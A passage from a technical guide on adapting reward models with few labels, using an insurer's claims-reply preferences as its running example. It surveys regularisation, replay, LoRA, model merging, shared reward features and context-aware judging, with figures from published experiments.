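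Even the head has far more weights than the firm has labels, so the firm also needs to limit how far the weights move. It can do this by adding the penalty from the previous section, $\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, to the average loss, where $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights.

Suppose training adjusts only the margin in the flood comparison, which starts at −0.8 because the base model favours the wrong answer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the margin ends at +0.78 and the staff's chosen answer ranks first. With $\lambda = 1$, it ends at −0.49 and the wrong answer still ranks first. A penalty strong enough to stop one mistaken label from changing the ranking also stops one correct label, and changing the ranking then requires several comparisons that agree.

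The number of updates also limits how far training moves the model, so the insurer can't use published settings as they are. *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, whose experiment is described below, made one pass through about 49,000 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 770 updates, with a very small step size of $10^{-6}$. The same settings would give the insurer three updates and leave its model almost unchanged. The insurer will need smaller batches and more passes. It can choose the number of passes by cross-validation, and should include the unchanged base model among the candidates.

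Training only some of a reward model's weights can reduce its accuracy. In the *GRAM* experiments, Wang and colleagues froze part of the network in some reward models during training. On test comparisons from the same source as the training data, freezing lowered accuracy in all four cases, by 1.4 to 5.3 points. On RewardBench, a public benchmark of general preferences, it raised the scores of both models with 8 billion weights and lowered the scores of both with 3 billion. However, these models trained on 400,000 comparisons, and a firm with 150 has more reason to worry about overfitting.

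### Refining, adding and reversing a preference

The number of labels the firm needs depends on how the base model already scores the property it wants to train. The firm can check this by averaging the base model's margins over pairs that differ mainly in that property, counting a margin as positive when the answer the firm wants scores higher. If the average is positive, the firm only has to *refine* a preference the model already has. If it is close to zero, the firm has to *add* a preference, and if it is negative, *reverse* one.

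A simplified calculation shows how much harder a reversal is. Let $w_0$ be the base model's margin on pairs that differ only in whether an answer guesses a payout. The firm collects $k$ labels on such pairs, and a share $p$ of them favour the answer without a guess. Training minimises the total loss plus a penalty $\frac{c}{2}(w-w_0)^2$. If $w_0$ is negative, the fitted margin $w$ comes out positive only when

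$$k\left(p-\tfrac12\right) > c\,|w_0|.$$

With $c = 5$ and $w_0 = -2$, the firm needs more than 25 labels to get the right sign if 90% of them agree, and more than 50 if 70% do. If the base model's preference for guesses is weaker, with $w_0 = -0.8$, these thresholds fall to 10 and 20. When $w_0$ is zero, any majority gives the right sign, and when $w_0$ is positive, the sign is already right without any labels.

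Refining the base model still takes some care in choosing pairs. Suppose the model scores answers slightly higher for explaining the next step in a claim, but raises the score more for friendly padding. Pairs that differ only in whether they explain the next step won't help much, because the model already ranks them correctly. The staff need to label pairs that compare a terse answer that includes the next step with a friendly one that omits it, since only these show how much weight one property should have relative to the other.

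The base model probably has no preference about quoting the policy clause, so training has to add one. Training therefore depends entirely on the firm's pairs to separate quoting from brevity and tone.

The ban on guessing a payout is a reversal. The base model may well score guesses higher because the public generally likes specific answers, and training could then lower the reward for every figure, including the £250 excess stated in the customer's policy. To prevent this, the insurer should include pairs in which the staff prefer the answer with a figure because the figure comes from the policy. Reversals also dominate the early updates, because a pair with a margin of −2 carries about seven times as much weight in the gradient as a pair with a margin of +2.

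### What training on general preferences contributes

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, gave an early description of the full three-stage procedure. A developer starts with a language model, trains it on general comparisons to make a base reward model, and then trains that model further on the customised comparisons. To test this, they had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions in the roles of a researcher, a manager, a talk-show host and a poet. For the business domain, they counted the manager's answer as better than the others, and they labelled the other domains in the same way.

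A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, trained directly on the customised comparisons, had an average accuracy of 77.89% across the four domains. Training it first on about 91,000 general comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness raised the average to 83.07%. The gain was largest for the researcher's answers (7.1 points) and smallest for the talk-show host's (3.0). A version of LLaMA already trained to follow instructions gained only 2.4 points on average. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the answers it was trained on.

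Two features of the data limit what an organisation can conclude. First, nobody compared the answers, so a reward model could score well just by distinguishing a poet's style from a manager's. That is easier than learning when a claims handler would want a figure left out. Second, the dataset held about 52,000 comparisons, over 300 times as many as the insurer can train on. With so many labels, a model could learn much of what the general stage teaches without going through that stage.

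General training seems to help more when labels are scarce. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then continued training them on human preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The forum training helped more when the dataset was small, with gains of over 10% on some parts of the benchmarks.

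The forum data didn't have to match the subject of the test. In a smaller trial with 800,000 forum pairs, a model trained only on the mathematics board correctly predicted 62.9% of people's choices between chatbot answers, against 62.8% for one trained on the whole site. An insurer can therefore expect a base reward model to be useful even if it has seen few insurance questions. More forum data steadily improved results on tests of spotting flawed answers, but not on tests of subjective preference. *WorldPM* attributes this partly to the model becoming more neutral about length and richness, while some of the tests favoured particular styles. The insurer's house style will probably have to be learned from its own labels, however large the base model's training set.

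General reward models can also be weak in an unfamiliar setting. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that a small reward model trained for Arabic with a small targeted dataset outperformed leading general models on Arabic comparisons. Its training also used a larger language model, so the gain didn't come from the targeted data alone.

### A few thousand labels, and many answers without any

The best-known evidence that a small labelled set can work nearly as well as a large one comes from *GRAM*. Wang and colleagues further trained their generative reward model, which had already learned general preferences, on comparisons of summaries. With 3,000 labels it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on the full set of 92,000.

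Disagreement among labellers may explain part of this near-tie. The labels come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and its labellers disagreed often enough to cap any model's measured accuracy somewhere between 73% and 84%. Both results fall inside that range, so the extra 89,000 labels may have had little room to improve the score. Even 3,000 labels is 20 times the insurer's training set, and the smallest labelled set in this test had 1,000 comparisons.

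What sets *GRAM* apart is a stage of training that needs no preference labels. The model sees a prompt $x$ and learns to write two answers to it, one after the other, by minimising

$$-\log\pi(y_a \mid x) - \log\pi(y_b \mid x, y_a).$$

From this loss, the model learns what answers to such prompts look like and how two answers to the same prompt can differ, which gives the later training on labels better features to work with. The loss does not indicate which answer is better. Removing its second term lowered the RewardBench score by 1.9 points, and the drop was especially large in the adaptation tests.

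In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied only the unlabelled pairs they trained on first. Each run then trained on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

| Unlabelled pairs | Accuracy after 5,000 labels |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

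Unrelated text accounts for 10.9 of the 18.2 points between the first and last rows, which is consistent with the results for the forum data. The other 7.3 points come from text of the right kind. The model in the third row still scores below the 75.6% that *GRAM* reached with only 3,000 labels after general preference training. This suggests that general preference training probably helps too, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

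An organisation may have few labels but plenty of text. The insurer could take several thousand old enquiries, pair each reply its staff sent with a second answer from a language model, and train the reward model on these pairs before using any labels. The reward model would then have seen how clauses, excesses and loss adjusters come up in real replies. The insurer probably can't collect 100,000 pairs, and *GRAM* doesn't show how much of the benefit a few thousand would give. The insurer also has to remove customers' personal details before training.

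*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a reward model that writes out its reasons before naming the better answer. After further training on 1,000 comparisons of answers about science and technology, the model was 17.1 points more accurate than an ordinary language model trained as a reward model on the same comparisons. The comparisons came from HelpSteer3, a public dataset that also supplied some of the earlier training data for *GRAM-R²*. Some of this advantage may therefore come from earlier training on similar or even identical examples, which an organisation with private data can't count on.

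### Label smoothing

A model that trains for long on 150 comparisons can get every one of them right. The ordinary loss still falls as the margins grow, so training keeps pushing them apart. *Label smoothing* removes the incentive. Instead of aiming for a probability of 1 for the preferred answer, it aims for $1-\epsilon$. If $m$ is the margin in favour of that answer, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m) = -\log\sigma(m) + \epsilon\, m.$$

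The two sides are equal because $\log\sigma(-m) = \log\sigma(m) - m$. The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large margins. It is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-\epsilon$, which is a margin of 2.2 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the margin exceeds this, further training pushes it back down. In effect, the firm assumes that one label in ten is wrong, which is realistic for staff labels.

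On the smaller version of *GRAM*, smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on comparisons from the training source and from 82.1% to 83.6% on RewardBench. A smoothing value of 0.1 gave the best results on RewardBench, and larger values made the model worse. The same formula works for a scalar reward model. Smoothing pulls margins towards a moderate size rather than towards the base model's values, so it limits overconfidence but doesn't by itself preserve what the base model learned.

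### Forgetting, and how to limit it

Training on a narrow set of examples can damage abilities that earlier training built up, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. For policy models, *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the drop in average benchmark performance from the starting model. A similar measure works for a reward model:

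$$F = A_{\text{general}}(\text{base}) - A_{\text{general}}(\text{adapted}),$$

where $A_{\text{general}}$ is accuracy on ordinary public comparisons. These are plentiful, so the insurer can measure general ability much more precisely than it can measure fit to its own preferences. With 2,000 public comparisons, the 95% interval is about ±2 points.

A drop in accuracy on public comparisons can be an intended result of the training. If the insurer has trained its model to score short answers higher, the model will get some comparisons wrong because people chose the longer answer. A drop on pairs of similar length, where neither answer guesses a figure, is a better sign that the model has lost something the insurer wanted to keep.

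The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes earlier general examples into the new training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence for language models, and cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replay also improved performance on the new task. The insurer might use batches of eight, with two of its own comparisons and six public ones. It should first discard public comparisons that contradict its own preferences, because they would keep training the model to favour long answers and estimates.

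Some developers release a reward model without its training data. The firm can then collect any pairs of answers to general questions and penalise changes in the base model's margins on them:

$$\mu \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(m_\theta(j) - m_{\theta_0}(j)\big)^2.$$

These $N$ pairs need no human labels, because the base model supplies the targets. The penalty acts directly on the scores, which the firm cares about, whereas a penalty on the weights treats every weight as equally important. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) lists a related remedy for language models called self-distillation, in which the starting model helps generate the new training data so that the data stays close to what the model had already learned.

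Cheng and colleagues used a different kind of anchor. Their model kept the layer that predicts the next token, and during customised training it also had to predict the text of the prompts and preferred answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the model kept much more of its accuracy on general preferences, and average accuracy on the customised ones was 82.90% instead of 83.07%. The test set had only about 2,600 comparisons, so a difference of 0.17 points is well within the noise. At $\mu = 1$, customised accuracy fell noticeably. The method may work because the network can't discard its general features while predicting text still depends on them. The insurer already has the preferred answers, so the method requires only some extra computing.

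Using more varied general data before the customised stage also reduced forgetting in the experiment, but average customised accuracy was slightly lower, at 82.16%.

### Keeping the base model's weights intact

LoRA leaves the original weights untouched, so it is a natural candidate for preventing forgetting. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk et al., 2025) tested it on reward models for robots, with 20 to 400 comparisons per task. Each robot could already do a task, such as closing a drawer, and the new comparisons favoured a particular style of doing it, such as approaching from the right. In the simulations, the labels came from a simulated judge with an error rate of about 10%. One of LoRA's two added matrices started at zero, so the adapted reward model was identical to the base model until the first update.

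When Marta and colleagues instead trained the full reward model on 200 comparisons about the drawer, it gave high rewards only in a narrow region near the preferred approach. The robot learned to avoid the left side but could end up pushing the table rather than closing the drawer. An insurer's equivalent would be a reward model that penalises payout guesses so heavily that it gives its highest score to a polite refusal to answer.

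In all 12 simulated settings, the low-rank version kept more of the original task than full training did. On a button-pressing task with 200 comparisons, its average return on the original reward was 1,044, against 210 for full training. A real four-legged robot successfully followed a person in 65% of 20 trials with the low-rank version, against 10% with full training. However, full training did better on the new style in four of the 12 simulated settings, so reducing forgetting sometimes meant adapting less.

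Replay, which trains the reward model on the original comparisons along with the new ones, was competitive with the low-rank version. On the same button-pressing task, the model trained with replay scored 1,035 on the original reward and did better than the low-rank version on the new style. Many of these averages varied widely across five runs, so small differences mean little.

The results may not carry over to text. The robots' reward models had three hidden layers of 256 units, and at rank 16 the added matrices were an eighth the size of a 256 × 256 matrix. In a large language model, the fraction is usually far smaller. The new styles also added a requirement to the original task, while the insurer wants to reverse some of the public's preferences. Marta and colleagues warn that low-rank matrices may not be enough when a model needs large changes.

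Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the scores stay sensible either, since the adapter's added matrices affect the score of every answer. But the insurer can switch the adapter off, so it could use the adapter for questions about claims and the base reward model for everything else. It would then need a way to decide which questions are about claims.

### Merging with a language model from the same field

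If the base reward model lacks knowledge of insurance, the firm can try to import some without collecting comparisons. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, averaged the weights of a reward model with those of a language model trained on a particular subject. Both had started from the same pretrained model, so their weights corresponded one to one. For the main layers of the network, the merged weights are

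$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}.$$

The merged model keeps the reward model's head, because the language model has none.

With $\lambda = 0.35$, merging in one of two mathematics models raised accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics questions from 68.2% to 85.2%. The other raised it to 79.6%, and best-of-16 sampling with that merged model solved 40.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 35.3%. Merging in a coding model improved the ranking of code but not the results of best-of-16 sampling on programming problems. The mathematics models lowered accuracy on difficult chat comparisons by about 3 points and on safety by about 1. Performance fell when $\lambda$ was large, and Lin and colleagues suggest a value between 0.2 and 0.5.

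As an alternative, they also trained the reward model further on the small labelled sets that a developer would need for choosing $\lambda$. These sets were probably tiny, since the reported accuracies on the coding set, 76.2% before training and 89.3% after, match 64 and 75 correct out of 84. The 89.3% was measured on the same comparisons the model had trained on. On RewardBench's coding questions, accuracy went from 78.9% to 78.8%, and other general results moved by about a point at most. So a brief run on perhaps 84 comparisons caused hardly any forgetting, but what the model learned didn't transfer to other coding questions.

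That result is less discouraging for the insurer than it looks, because the insurer wants the reward model to learn a few consistent preferences about one kind of letter, not to judge code better in general. For the same reason, merging is not enough on its own. Merging in a language model trained on policy documents and past correspondence might help the reward model recognise the right clause, but it would still have to learn from the labelled comparisons how the firm weighs a quotation against brevity. Lin and colleagues tested only mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong, and list finance and law among the fields still to try.

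The firm could use the same formula to average its adapted reward model with the base one. If the adapted model fits the staff's labels but has lost general ability, the firm can try several values of $\lambda$ and compare accuracy on the staff's labels with general accuracy at each, without further training. It can use cross-validation on the training half to help choose $\lambda$.

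## Fitting a few weights over features learned from many people

When the insurer trains a network further, its 150 comparisons have to determine both which features of an answer the reward model measures and how much each feature counts. If the model learns the features from other people's labels instead, the insurer needs its own comparisons only to fit a few weights, perhaps between two and 32.

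### Shared features and separate weights

Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of $d$ numbers that a network computes for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. These are the *reward features*. The reward for a person or organisation $h$ is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

The features are the same for everyone, and only the weights $w_h$ differ.

Suppose three features measure an answer's brevity, whether it quotes the policy clause, and its warmth. A customer asks the insurer whether her policy covers a bicycle stolen from a shed. One answer quotes the clause on outbuildings in two sentences. The other is longer and friendlier and quotes nothing. Subtracting the second answer's features from the first's gives $z = (+1, +1, -1)$. If the public's weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.8), the margin is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the short answer has a 43%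 chance of being preferred. If fitting to the staff's labels changes the weights to (0.9, 1.2, 0.1), the margin becomes 2.0 and the chance rises to 88%.

Three research groups proposed this design at about the same time: *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. All of them train in two stages. In the first, a developer collects comparisons from $m$ raters, records who gave each label, and fits the features and every rater's weights together:

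$$\min_{\phi,\,w_1,\dots,w_m}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j} \log\sigma\Big(w_i\cdot\big[\phi(x_{ij},y^c_{ij})-\phi(x_{ij},y^r_{ij})\big]\Big),$$

where $y^c$ is the answer that the rater chose and $y^r$ the one they rejected. Recording who gave each label matters. If half the raters like warmth and half dislike it, their labels cancel out in a pooled dataset, and the network has little reason to represent warmth at all. When it can give each rater a separate weight, a warmth feature improves its predictions for both halves.

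In the second stage, the developer freezes the features and fits only the newcomer's weights. With $z_i$ as the feature difference in the newcomer's $i$-th comparison, preferred answer first, the problem is

$$\min_{w}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(w\cdot z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2.$$

This is ordinary logistic regression. The loss has a single lowest point, so the fit can't get stuck on a worse solution, as training a whole network can. Shenfeld and colleagues set $w_0$ to zero, but setting it to the public's average weights lets the insurer benefit from the base model's preferences. With 150 labels, the error rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ from the section on small samples falls from 5.2 with 4,096 weights to 0.46 with 32.

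Learned features don't come with names like "brevity". Shenfeld and colleagues point out that applying any invertible linear transformation to the features leaves the rewards unchanged if the weights are adjusted to compensate. They had GPT-4 describe the answers that scored highest and lowest on each feature, and some descriptions were recognisable, such as formal against informal. Some of the insurer's features may not have such a clear meaning.

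Bose and colleagues also require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. The margin between two answers is then a weighted average of the features' separate margins. If every feature scores a friendlier answer above a terser one, no permitted weights can rank the terser one first. An organisation that wants to reverse a public preference should therefore use a version without this restriction.

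### Why the number of raters matters

The first stage needs many people as well as many labels. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* proves this with a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on the collected labels and its average loss over the whole population. If each of $m$ raters labels $n$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

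The loss runs from 0 to 1. $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much raters' average losses differ. Only $V_{\text{within}}$ shrinks when each rater labels more comparisons.

Suppose that $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 60 raters and 100 labels each, the bound is 0.062. Unlimited labels from the same 60 raters would lower it only to 0.061, while spreading the original 6,000 labels over 600 raters would lower it to 0.015. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a different rater.

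The formula above applies to a model fixed in advance. A second result covers a model chosen by training and adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the model's complexity. This result also applies to newcomers if fitting their weights is counted as part of the model. An organisation choosing among published feature models should therefore ask how many people labelled the training data. The advice to use many raters doesn't apply to the insurer's own labels, since the insurer isn't trying to represent a population's average.

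### Accuracy with few labels

To test the method, the same paper simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as an answer's length or its share of adverbs. A language model with 2 billion parameters learned 32 features from the labels of 60 such raters, without access to the 13 properties. It was then tested on predicting the choices of 500 new simulated raters.

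| Labels from each new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward model for everyone reached 62.6%, so adapting on five labels or fewer was worse than not adapting. Most of the improvement came by 30 labels, although the result at 30 labels is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The insurer already has enough labels that more would add little. The advantage carried over to best-of-$n$ sampling, where the adapted model's chosen answers beat the single model's more often as $n$ grew to 40.

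Shenfeld and colleagues got good results from similarly small numbers of labels. They tested their method on language models playing people with two traits each, such as a taste for concise responses. It scored 77% with 5 answers from a new person, 83% with 10 and 85% with 20. They call these figures win rates in one part of the paper and a measure of ranking accuracy in another. With 40 labels per person, using more than six features brought little further gain.

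They also chose which pairs to ask about. Their rule picks the pair with the largest $z^\top H^{-1} z$, where $H$ is the sum of $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,zz^\top$ over the pairs already answered, plus a small constant. This value is large when a pair differs in some respect that earlier pairs left unclear. Fifteen chosen pairs were as informative as more than 40 random ones. In several experiments described earlier, choosing pairs hardly beat random choice. It may work better here because only a handful of weights are uncertain, but the answers also came from simulated people, who are more predictable than claims staff.

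In a trial with 28 volunteers, the method learned each person's weights from 15 choices. The volunteers then preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. The features came entirely from the simulated people, so this result suggests that features can transfer to people who didn't help create them. But the trial didn't compare the personalised answers with ones tuned to the volunteers' average taste, so some of the gain may have come from preferences they shared.

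### Learning where to start

With very few labels, the starting weights matter a great deal. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, chose them by a method called *Meta Reward Modeling*. It treats each rater in the training data as practice for adapting to a newcomer. It sets aside 10% of the rater's labels, takes one step of training on those from the shared starting weights $w_0$,

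$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{small}}(w_0),$$

and measures the loss of $w_i$ on the other 90%. It then changes both $w_0$ and the features to reduce that second loss. The starting weights therefore don't have to suit anyone particularly well as they are, provided that one step from them leads somewhere good.

If the bicycle comparison is the insurer's only label and $\alpha = 0.5$, one step moves the weights from (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) to (0.49, 0.59, 0.51), and the short answer's chance of being preferred rises from 43% to 64%. All three weights move by the same amount because one comparison isn't enough to tell whether the staff chose the answer for its brevity, its clause or its lack of warmth.

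The method also gives more influence to raters whose preferences the model predicts poorly. It multiplies each rater's loss $L_i$ by $\sigma((L_i-\tau)/\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in the current batch and $\gamma$ controls how sharply this factor changes around $\tau$.

Cai and colleagues tested this on real people from two datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot conversations, with only a handful of labels from each newcomer. The Reddit dataset contains comparisons of summaries, with 50 labels from each of its 20 newcomers. The two Reddit columns below differ only in how many labels each of the 20 training raters supplied. All figures are accuracy on newcomers.

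| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training rater | Reddit, 150 per training rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model, unchanged | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| One new model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| *LoRe*, as rerun by Cai and colleagues | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

Cai and colleagues also report slightly higher figures for their method (65.2%, 69.6% and 69.8%), but with a newer base reward model than most of the competing methods used. In the like-for-like comparison above, training one new model on everyone's labels gained 4.7 points on PRISM, and separate weights for each person added only 0.7. On Reddit, the shared model gained 5.2 to 5.6 points and the separate weights added 1.2 to 1.3.

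Accuracy rose for every method as newcomers supplied more labels. Meta Reward Modeling led most clearly when labels were scarcest, while *LoRe* improved noticeably only with more labels. Removing the learned starting point lowered PRISM accuracy from 64.9% to 63.1%, the largest drop from removing any component. Using more than two features brought no clear benefit.

The method was right only 37.9% of the time for the tenth of PRISM newcomers whose preferences it predicted worst. Each of them had few test comparisons, so that figure is partly due to chance. Still, a good average doesn't guarantee a good result for a single newcomer such as the insurer.

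The *LoRe* row conflicts with the original paper. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on new PRISM users, against 61.0% for a single model trained on everyone. The rerun gives 63.1%, slightly below its own single model. Both groups excluded people with fewer than six conversations and averaged over 20 random splits, and the results varied by only about a point between splits, so some other difference between the set-ups must explain the gap. Until that difference is found, the insurer shouldn't plan on a 10-point gain from four labels.

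### Learned encoders and hand-chosen features

A reward model can also adapt to a new person without fitting any weights for them. In 2024, Kobalczyk and colleagues proposed a way to do this with *neural processes*. In this kind of model, one network turns each of the person's labelled comparisons into a list of numbers and combines the lists, typically by averaging, into a summary of the person. A second network takes the summary and an answer as input and computes the reward. Training on many people teaches the first network what a few choices imply about the rest of someone's preferences.

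This is more flexible than a weighted sum because the summary can change the reward in any way the second network has learned. However, extra labels may have little effect. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a similar method, variational preference learning, which also summarises a person's choices with a network. It scored 78% with 5 answers and 80% with either 10 or 20, while their weighted sum kept improving, reaching 85%. *LoRe* reports the same pattern, with summaries that hardly changed as people supplied more labels. An insurer with 150 comparisons would therefore gain little from many of them.

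Developers can also choose the features by hand. In an early example, also from 2024, Nath and colleagues worked on summaries of product reviews for online shops. They picked properties that matter in that field, such as faithfulness to the reviews, and trained a small network to turn scores on those properties into a reward. People who know the business supplied much of what the model would otherwise have had to learn from comparisons. A hand-chosen feature can measure something that no public rater has considered. It also has a name, so the head of claims could look at its weight and object to it.

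### A rule that no rater ever held

Fitting only the weights assumes that some weighted sum of the shared features matches the organisation's preference. In mathematical terms, the preference lies in the *span* of the features. If it doesn't, the true reward is

$$r_{\text{org}}(x,y) = w^\star\cdot\phi(x,y) + e(x,y),$$

where $e$ is the part that the features can't express. More labels bring the fitted weights closer to $w^\star$ but leave $e$ untouched.

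Suppose the insurer requires its staff to write that a loss "may be covered", not that it "is covered", until an adjuster has inspected it. No public rater has a reason to care about this, and many probably prefer the definite answer. Two answers that differ only in this phrase have the same brevity, clause-quoting and warmth, so their feature difference is (0, 0, 0) and the margin is zero whatever the weights. Even after 1,000 labels, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

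Real features will probably differ a little between the two answers. If one feature measures confidence and the compliant answer scores 0.1 lower on it, a weight of −20 would give that answer a margin of 2. The same weight would also heavily penalise a confident statement of the office's opening hours. A penalty on large weights prevents this, but then the rule has little effect on the model's scores.

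The insurer can recognise this failure in the training data, because three weights, unlike 4,096, can't memorise 150 labels. If the fitted model keeps getting the "may be covered" pairs wrong in training, the features are probably missing something. Accuracy on those pairs will also stay flat as the insurer goes from 50 to 100 to 150 labels. The insurer can also train a LoRA adapter, which can change the features, on the same comparisons. If the adapter does clearly better on those pairs in cross-validation, the weighted sum is too limited.

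The insurer may be able to fix this by adding one feature, $c(x,y)$, that equals 1 when an answer promises cover and 0 otherwise, and fitting its weight along with the others. A weight of −3 would give the compliant answer a 95% chance of being preferred. For a rule without exceptions, instead of fitting a weight, the insurer can discard every answer that breaks the rule before scoring the rest.

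Most published results can't show how often this problem arises, because the experimenters built their newcomers from the same components as the training raters. The 500 simulated people differed only in which of the 13 properties they liked. In one test of *LoRe*, each newcomer's taste was an exact mixture of the same ten reward models, and the method reached 93% accuracy with nine labels. Some weighted sum was bound to fit these simulated people. With the real people in PRISM, separate weights gained less than a point in the rerun, though noisy labels and having few labels per person may explain much of the difference from the simulated results.

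Two experiments test the assumption more directly, with conflicting results. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* refitted the last layer of an ordinary reward model, whose features were learned from pooled labels. With ten labels per newcomer, accuracy was 62.9%, hardly better than the 62.6% without adaptation and far below the 70.5% for features learned with each rater's labels kept separate. The paper concludes that pooled features can't capture how people differ. But the refitted layer had 1,024 weights instead of 32, so ten labels may have been too few.

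Cai and colleagues built their features on the internal numbers of an ordinary base reward model, which they left fixed. The gains of about 5 points from a single new model show that those numbers contained useful information missing from the original scores. An insurer with a standard base reward model therefore has a reasonable chance of finding most of its preferences in the model's internal numbers, but probably not its rule about "may be covered".

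### From one person to an organisation

These methods treat a newcomer as a single person with one set of preferences. But several people label the insurer's comparisons, and the insurer wants the model to learn the policy they share, not their individual habits. Suppose three claims handlers agree on everything except warmth, which they weight at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. If the third handler labels 60% of the pairs and the others 20% each, a pooled fit gives warmth a weight of roughly 0.46, although two of the three want 0.1.

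Statisticians have a standard way to deal with this, which is to give each handler $k$ a small correction $u_k$ to the shared weights:

$$\min_{w,\,u}\; -\sum_{i}\log\sigma\big((w+u_{k(i)})\cdot z_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_k\|u_k\|^2.$$

Here $k(i)$ is the handler who labelled comparison $i$. The insurer scores answers with $w$ alone, so one busy handler's habits affect the result less. The shared weights are still a kind of average of the staff's preferences, so before the fit, the head of claims' rulings should replace any labels they contradict.

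The Reddit data resemble this situation more than PRISM does, because the labellers all followed the same researchers' instructions. Pooling 2,000 labels from 20 of them raised accuracy on the other 20 from 62.6% to 67.8%, and separate weights for each labeller then added about a percentage point. If claims staff are similar, the insurer will gain most from learning their common standard and little from modelling each handler. But 2,000 labels is over 13 times as many as the insurer can train on.

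*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* also tests its method on groups. It used eight public reward models as raters, each reflecting the average opinion of many people, and held out each in turn as the newcomer. A second version used ten reward models on another dataset. With 50 labels from the newcomer, separate weights matched or beat both a single model and the refitted last layer in most cases. This is encouraging because an organisation's preferences are also collective. But all these reward models learned from general human preferences, so the one held out was probably similar to the others. An insurer with its own rules may differ much more.

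Organisations also tend to have conditional preferences. For example, the insurer wants the policy excess stated but no guessed payout. A single weight on figures can't express that, so the features must already distinguish figures the policy supports from those it doesn't. Individuals have conditional preferences too, but a claims manual may contain dozens of them, so the insurer will probably have to supply some of the features itself.

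## Stating the preference in words or examples

The insurer can state its rule about "may be covered" in one sentence, but hundreds of labels may fail to teach it to a model that lacks the right feature. The firm can instead give a model a description of the preference, a list of criteria or a few labelled examples, along with the answers to score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. The firm can then use its comparisons to improve and test the description.

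### Judging answers in a stated context

In 2024, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested how well reward models and judge models use such descriptions. They argued that people often disagree about two answers because the question leaves out who is asking and why. Their remedy was to settle the context $c$ before judging the answers. Let $m_c$ be the true margin in that context, $\hat m_c$ the model's estimate of it, and $\hat c$ the description that the model actually receives. Then

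$$|m_c - \hat m_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |m_c - \hat m_c| + |\hat m_c - \hat m_{\hat c}|.$$

For the insurer, $c$ is its real preference and $\hat c$ is the head of claims' written description of it. The term $|m_c - \hat m_c|$ is the error the model would make even with a perfect description, so only a better model can reduce it. The term $|\hat m_c - \hat m_{\hat c}|$ is the error due to gaps in the description, which better writing reduces.

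To measure how well models use a good description, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers changes with the context, so a model that isn't given the context can only guess.

| Model | No context | One-sentence criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model (Mistral, 7 billion parameters) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
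| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion) as judge | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| The Mistral model after training on such examples | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

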